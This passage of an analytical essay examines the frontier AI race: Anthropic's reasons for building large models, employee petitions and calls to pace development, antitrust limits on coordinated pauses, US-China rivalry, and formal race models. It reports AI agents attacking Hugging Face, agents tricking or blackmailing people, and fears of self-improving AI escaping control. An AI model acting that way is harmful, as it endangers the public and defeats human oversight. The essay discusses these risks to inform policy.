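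Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's fullest defence of its decision to join the race. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would need access to large ones to prove it. The company also thought that safety research alone was not enough, and that safety researchers had to be able to put their results into real systems quickly. It admitted that this was a "difficult trade-off", because its work might speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Amodei's later argument about setting an example fits this reasoning, since rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is losing.

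Anthropic's early conduct fitted this defence well. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By 2026, Dubach writes, the company was "one of the most aggressive frontier scalers". Its commercial success gives it influence over rivals but also gives them a reason to hurry. Anthropic does not claim that its example can lead the industry to adopt every safeguard it will need. It wrote in February 2026 that the safeguards needed for much more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action".

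## The view that no developer can slow down alone

Anthropic's remark about collective action points to a less hopeful view of competition, in which developers can fully understand the danger and still race because a company that stops alone falls behind without making anyone much safer. People who hold this view want restraints that bind every frontier developer.

### Fear without restraint

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 to warn the public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that many executives and senior researchers use moderate language with the press but admit their fear in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon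 considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers can see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

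Hubinger is about as aware of the threat as anyone could be, and he did not resign. His choice shows that a company can have people who believe in the threat in senior posts and still go on training stronger models. It doesn't show that fear has no effect, because someone who works on alignment may reasonably think that he reduces the danger by staying.

Coxon's former colleagues may be right that stopping alone would change little. Competition can also distort people's judgement of whether they ought to stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors and therefore conclude that it should keep going. If four companies all think they are the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. In the spring of 2026, Altman hinted at a related temptation when he spoke of a "ring of power"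 effect, after the ring in Tolkien's novels that corrupts even those who mean to do good with it.

Such complaints used to be about particular companies. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Coxon left the industry, and his criticism covered Anthropic too.

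### From an option to pause to a plan for pacing

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement published in June 2026, describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and warns that full recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the company said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

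Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, everyone might be less safe. These are the preferences of a player in an assurance game, who will hold back if the others do.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group critical of the proposal, disputes that recursive self-improvement would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI system. If the group is right, a pause would delay useful technology to prevent a much smaller danger than Anthropic has in mind.

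"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition, followed on 28 July, days after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces the whole text. The signatories see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them. They write that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

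The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote about it, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. By an early count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These are small minorities, but the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Musk's company was not represented.

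The letter is good evidence that many well-informed people feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they are unable, since citing competitive pressure also gives them an excuse. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed about it as AI experts disagree about the chance of destroying civilisation. thezvi replies that the wording was deliberately vague so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad the risk is or whether it is time to act.

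Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

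His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this coordination will need government support.
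3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. Felstead cites a finding by METR, a testing organisation, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so during a one-year delay researchers would be dealing with considerably weaker systems than they would otherwise face.

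Anthropic's position is not entirely consistent. In June it expected to pause temporarily if others did. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks only for a slower pace. He may be ruling out a long general halt while still allowing a short, conditional one, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want that made clear.

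### Agreed limits and a way to check them

An agreement needs a limit that every party can understand in advance. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would then learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Researchers would investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk, and developers would resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

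A developer that reports a failed test under its own safety framework may fall behind while its rivals carry on. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, its rivals stop too, so it has less reason to hide the result. But those rivals would have a strong reason to argue that their models are not similar to the one that failed. The scheme also depends on clear test results, which Anthropic could not get for biological weapons.

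In his November essay, Amodei proposes a different kind of limit, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In principle, this would not require proof that any one model is dangerous. The parties would have to agree on how to measure the share of research that AI does, which each company now judges for itself.

Each party must also be able to check that the others have stopped. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who sees the training process can report a breach before the new model exists, whereas an outsider who tests finished models would learn of it too late.

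Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival asked to give up its lead based on these evaluators' reports could reasonably want ones Anthropic had neither chosen nor paid, even though these ties don't show that either organisation would conceal a breach.

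Checks alone would be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties. Amodei seems to accept this. He calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He adds that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. American law may forbid them to do so.

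### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are the standard example of a per se violation. A coordinated pause would closely resemble such an agreement, because rival companies would promise each other to hold back new models.

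Safety might fail as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to advise it whether to risk years of litigation to learn how the courts would rule.

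The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each company decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little to sue over. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with a common auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this is more defensible than a direct pact, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A formal pact among the companies carries the greatest risk, because the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make it effective would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

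The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay, which asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that he knew the plan was legally doubtful.

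The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the per se rule would not require them to. They must prove an agreement, however, and several executives saying publicly that they favour a slower pace does not amount to a promise to one another. Still, the case shows that a friendly administration could not remove the legal risk by declining to prosecute, because private plaintiffs can seek treble damages (three times their proven losses) and state attorneys general decide for themselves whether to sue.

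Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers who stopped to obey a law would not be conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing safe harbours, such as the one in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection.

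Others doubt that companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers. Felstead, who takes the danger seriously, also opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would stop companies from using safety talks as cover for ordinary collusion. His narrower remedy seems right, because companies can share research on safeguards without deciding together when to release products, and only joint decisions about releases clearly need new legal permission.

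### Whose interests the calls serve

Many critics see the calls for restraint as good business. Describing a product as powerful enough to threaten the world also advertises its power. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before its June essay.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic version of the charge, that Anthropic turns a cost of its own into a cost for its rivals if it accepts evaluators and then persuades governments to impose them on everyone. The newspaper calls this a case of "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's name for alliances between people who want a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales, for example, were supported by both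 preachers and the bootleggers who sold alcohol illegally. The newspaper says Amodei plays both roles.

The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies that cannot afford to comply. The rules Amodei describes would apply to frontier developers, so they would burden a small company only once it came close to the frontier. This burden is lighter than the critics suggest, but it would still matter to a newcomer hoping to overtake Anthropic.

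The suspicion that leaders invented their fears to sell products is much weaker. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. People with no AI product to sell share the concern. Soares thinks the companies' employees understate the danger. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that asked developers to pause for six months, though none did.

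Coxon's resignation is also very unlikely to have been a marketing stunt. He left two months before he would have received any of his shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the outlet that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This doesn't prove that he is right about AI.

A developer can sincerely propose a slowdown and still profit from it. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that fears losing its place will accept restraint more readily if its competitors' places are also fixed, but a cartel would want the same agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.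 His objection is a good reason for public authorities to set the pace, but not for thinking that a slower pace is unnecessary.

In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI writes that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong to democratic processes. Critics reply that companies favour regulation in general but resist particular bills when they come to a vote. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that Anthropic first opposed the bill and then offered only hedged support. Before the governor vetoed the bill, Amodei told him that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this."

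A company can want regulation and still have good reasons to dislike a draft. But if it believes that only binding rules can let it slow down, it should be willing to accept an imperfect rule that binds its rivals equally, because otherwise it stays in the race it says it cannot leave. Anthropic's hesitation in 2024 is hard to reconcile with that belief, although Amodei did not yet think that slowing down made sense. In his November 2026 essay, he asks for legislation that would limit his own company's speed, and thezvi notes that he also opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws, which a company seeking weaker regulation would probably welcome.

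## The view that falling behind a rival is the greater danger

A law limiting every American developer would still leave Chinese developers free to continue. The Trump administration considers this reason enough not to slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He also said there would be "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and suggested that America's large defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* adds that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may have used strong language to persuade them.

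Two days later President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he worried about being "put in a very bad position" if America failed to win, and that he estimated its lead over China at about a year. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also considers an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary.

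Bessent sounded more cooperative by November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He still expected them to compete for supremacy and did not propose a slower pace. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that in May he had told CNBC that America could discuss AI with China only "because we are in the lead", which would make staying ahead a condition even for negotiating about safety.

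People may fear falling behind for different reasons, and these reasons support different policies. They may worry that a hostile state will gain power, that a careless developer will reach dangerous capabilities first, or that defenders will lack AI strong enough to stop an attack.

### The power of a rival state

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). According to the critical essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, the futures he fears include swarms of billions of armed drones and a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does. In May Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 and argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can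 shape its rules.

Some people also think a country that lost its lead could never regain it. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) reports this argument from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps build better AI, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind may find it "impossible" ever to catch up. He wants developers to be as careful as humanly possible, but not to slow down.

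Brose's argument is plausible but incomplete. If a country stays six months behind while progress speeds up, those six months represent a growing difference in ability, which could matter enormously in a war. But the country behind can also copy the leader. American agencies accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of text from American models, and Bessent told a congressional committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. (Distilling a model means training another on its answers.) If Chinese developers depend on this as much as he implies, an American slowdown would eventually slow them too.

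Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread China's capabilities. The title refers to a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that alarmed Americans in the late 1950s but didn't exist.

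### A less careful developer

A developer might also race because it thinks its rivals are reckless. This argument differs from the one about state power because it would justify racing against a careless company in California but not against a Chinese company that took better precautions. Anthropic made this argument in June when it warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

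Suppose a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and a careless one has a 30 percent chance. If the careful company leaves the race, the risk is 30 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 20 percent. But if its presence makes both companies hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk is 30 percent again, the same as if the careful company had left.

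The argument therefore holds only if a company is right about its own caution and about its effect on others. Recent events give reasons for doubt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is good advice, but it is hard to reconcile with any developer's belief that it is the safe one.

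### AI as a defence against AI

Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects AI agents to be able to break into all but the most secure infrastructure. An agent deliberately trained to do harm may go further than its trainer intended, and some agents will pursue their own goals by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. AI may also help people engineer pathogens. Pachocki wants powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures.

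This would be a reason for speed even if every state were friendly and every developer careful, since criminals could still misuse AI. But it supports a narrower kind of speed than Bessent wants. Pachocki writes that there is a "narrow window" to improve the security of critical systems with the best models now available. Defenders can do that work without waiting for the next model, and slower development of new models would give them more time to do it. Stronger models may help them later, but those models will also be a new threat if they escape or thieves steal them.

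Defence may also be much harder in biology than in software. In *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times columnist wants American cyber defenders to have the latest AI before hackers do, but warns that an AI-created superbug would always have a "first-mover advantage". A software company can release a patch overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be made and given to people while the disease spreads.

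Pachocki writes of the defensive argument that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", and he wants developers' confidence in safety to limit how far they scale. An AI system that its developers can't align would be a poor defence against other unaligned systems.

### Why more fear can mean more speed

In the assurance game described earlier, fear of an AI disaster made a company more willing to slow down. Fear that a rival will win has the opposite effect, because it lowers the payoff from slowing down alone.

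With the payoffs used there, a government should slow if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow. Now suppose it comes to see a rival's victory as a catastrophe, so that slowing alone is worth −4 instead of 0. If the rival slows with probability *p*, the government expects 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 4 from slowing and still expects 1 + *p* from racing. It should now slow only if *p* is above five sixths, or about 83 percent.

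Bessent describes a more extreme case. If "nothing else matters" once China pulls ahead, even a small chance that China will keep going outweighs almost any reason to slow down, and he is certain that it will keep going. The existential pressure here is intense, but it leads to less restraint because the feared event is a rival's success. The reasoning also assumes that racing will prevent defeat, though a country can still lose the race, or win it and then lose control of the AI it has built.

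### What changed in Amodei's position

Amodei has held a version of this view. In his January essay, he called stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". If democracies slowed down, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Given AI's value to their economies and armies, and the lack of a meaningful way to enforce a limit, he didn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop. His objection to "substantially" slowing left some room for a modest delay.

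By September Amodei wanted democratic governments to attempt global coordination, the last of his three steps. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he called what America should do if China kept going "the toughest dilemma". He saw the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model. He thought a speed limit on AI progress might follow in the longer term, but the military advantage of pulling ahead would make agreement very hard. He said, "I don't know if it's possible, but we should try".

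He mainly changed his mind about how close the danger is and how useful extra time would be. The faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that developers needed time and could now use it to learn a great deal. When a year's delay is worth more, an agreement becomes worth pursuing even if it is unlikely to succeed.

His view of China changed much less. He still wants democracies to keep their lead and maintain export controls, and he opposes a complete ban on the technology partly because authoritarian countries would build it anyway. Kumari notes that he accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can pace themselves. He has not solved the enforcement problem he raised in January, but he now asks governments to work on it instead of treating it as a reason to dismiss the idea.

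### Winning without control

The most serious objection to racing is that the winner may not be able to control the AI it builds. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI that is powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant. The unrecoverable lead that Brose describes depends on AI that rapidly improves itself, and Amodei and Pachocki fear they could not keep that self-improvement under control.

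Suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, but the haste lowers its chance of controlling the AI it builds from 80 to 40 percent. Its chance of winning with AI it can control then falls from 40 to 32 percent. Someone who thinks haste reduces control only a little will conclude that racing raises this chance. Much of the disagreement between Bessent and the safety researchers is about how much haste reduces control, though Bessent rarely discusses this in public.

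Defenders of speed can fairly reply that losing the race does not protect a country either, because a rival's AI could also escape human control. This is a good argument against slowing down alone if the rival will rush ahead regardless. It also gives both countries a reason to slow down together, since neither would benefit from AI that nobody controls.

Control by the winning government might not prevent abuse of the technology. Amodei told CBS News that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. Bessent's distinction between "the good guys" and "the bad guys" barely accounts for this risk.

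### How talk of a race can help to create one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. A government that hears a rival talk about dominance may invest more to avoid being dominated, and the rival can then cite this investment as proof that it was right.

In September 2026, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused Washington of seeking dominance and said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He said this was why China is "so committed to push forward AI leadership", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Bessent makes a similar argument for America, saying it must race because China will. Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, but his reasoning shows how each side can see its own racing as defensive.

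Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, argues that American companies have promoted the idea of a race since 2017 to win contracts and avoid regulation. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, says people in Washington can get almost anything approved by linking it to China.

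These companies' interests are a reason to examine their claims closely, but some of them may well believe what they say. American rhetoric is also not the only source of China's ambitions. Its government announced in 2017 that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which started much of the alarm in Washington. Talk of a race probably makes the competition worse without being its only cause.

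The same criticism applies to people who want a slower race. In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He admits that the study did not cover the leaders who would negotiate, but those leaders need public support. He suggests that governments talk about what both countries stand to lose.

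False beliefs about a rival's safety measures can also start a race. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, thezvi writes that after details of changes to OpenAI's models leaked, Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have led to "a race to the bottom on monitorability". Other developers might have given up on reading their models' reasoning if they wrongly believed that OpenAI had done so.

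### Agreements and cheating

Even if the two countries used friendlier language, neither could tell from it whether the other had slowed down. When nobody can check an agreement, a country that breaks it gains a lead over one that complies. This is a strong reply to the view that goodwill would be enough.

The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable verification needs to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 3 if both slow and 4 if it cheats unnoticed. Suppose a country caught cheating gets 1, because the other side starts racing too. Keeping the agreement is then better if the chance of being caught is above one third. If a secret victory is worth 13 instead of 4, the chance has to be above five sixths. People who believe that "whoever wins AI wins" will therefore demand nearly perfect verification and expect their rivals to cheat.

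The largest training runs should be easier to verify than software in general, because they require thousands of advanced chips and inspectors can look for the buildings that house them. Better algorithms, or work spread over many small sites, would be harder to detect. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is cautious about whether international restraint is feasible, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before.

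America might also be able to slow down for a while without an agreement. *America First* claims that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI progress on its own. A three-month delay would leave nine months of the American lead if Trump is right that it is about a year, but only one month if it is closer to four months.

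## What formal models say about fear in a race

Whether a lead of a few months lets a front-runner be careful depends on what its rivals would risk to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem, and several later models respond to it. These models can't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic will do, but they show what must be true for greater threat awareness to make a race safer. Those conditions are stricter than Sutskever's prediction suggests.

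### How much safety a lead allows

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

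Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. With a lead of 0.2, for example, the follower must accept a risk of disaster at least 20 percentage points higher than the leader's to win.

If the follower undercuts the leader, it can expect just under *s* − Δ, the chance that its own hastier AI works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore gains nothing by cutting corners as long as

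*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, which matches the paper's result. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, that level is 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win by choosing a safety level of about 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to win.

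The leader still wins in this equilibrium, and it gives up safety only because the follower would otherwise overtake it. A larger lead or less enmity therefore makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

### Adding the fear of disaster

Armstrong and colleagues fix the payoff from a disaster at 0, so they do not ask what happens when teams come to fear it more. The following extension does not come from their paper. Suppose a disaster costs every team *D*, whoever causes it, so that the payoff is −*D* instead of 0. The follower now expects (*s* − Δ) − *D*(1 − *s* + Δ) from undercutting the leader and (1 − *e*)*s* − *D*(1 − *s*) from letting it win. Most of the terms in *D* cancel, and the follower holds back as long as

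*s* ≤ Δ(1 + *D*)/*e*.

The table gives the highest safety the leader can sustain when *e* is 1.

| Leader's advantage | *D* = 0 | *D* = 1 | *D* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Δ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fear helps a clear leader because the follower can win only by adding at least Δ to the risk of disaster, and the more it fears disaster, the less worthwhile that is. When rivals are level, either one can turn certain defeat into certain victory by being very slightly less safe than the other, which adds almost nothing to the risk. Each keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain, but neither team gains by becoming careful alone, because it would lose to a rival that still takes no precautions.

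Only the follower's *D* matters here. The leader already wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so becoming more frightened would not let it add more. If Anthropic were ahead and grew more alarmed, it could slow down without losing only if the company behind it were alarmed too.

Fear of a rival can also cancel the safety gained from fear of disaster. If the follower comes to think, as Bessent seems to, that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe, enmity rises to 1 + *D* and the highest sustainable safety falls back to Δ. With a lead (Δ) of 0.05 and *D* at 9, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

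If, as Amodei says, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, they would be near the bottom of the table. But the hopeless result for evenly matched rivals holds only if they know they are evenly matched and a small advantage decides the race.

### Information about rivals and information about danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. In this case, a team that cuts corners slightly improves its chances only slightly, because it may already be well ahead or well behind.

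In the paper's model, with two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. The risk is always lowest when no capabilities are known, but making them all public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity and µ are both low.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the same three risks are 60, 67 and 67 percent. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

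None of this is an argument for hiding the dangers of AI, because the information in the model concerns who is ahead. Every team already knows exactly how much risk each safety level carries. Companies would learn something about the danger from a finding that AI models deceive their developers, which could raise *D*. A ranking of the strongest AI models could instead show them that two companies are level.

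One announcement often does both, including the kind of demonstration Sutskever favours. A company that wants only to convey the danger could publish what went wrong in a test without showing everything the model can do.

If capabilities are unknown, fear increases safety even when the teams happen to be equally capable. Adding *D* to that version of the model gives a safety level of *s* = µ(1 + *D*)/(*en*). With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 0.5, safety is 0.25 when *D* is 0 and reaches 1 when *D* is 3.

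Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the original warning about information rests on two extreme assumptions, one of which is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. They think luck and judgement matter more than this assumption allows, since a developer might make progress by adding computing power or finding a better algorithm. In their model, how much a small advantage improves a team's odds depends on how decisive the race is.

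Public information makes teams compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn they are close. Emery and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. The abstract of a later version posted by Emery-Xu, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, reports the same result. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, because a slightly better benchmark score does not win a company the whole market.

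The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too and find that this makes the race more dangerous. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions, and each team can leave some of the work of preventing disaster to the other.

### A prize that seems close

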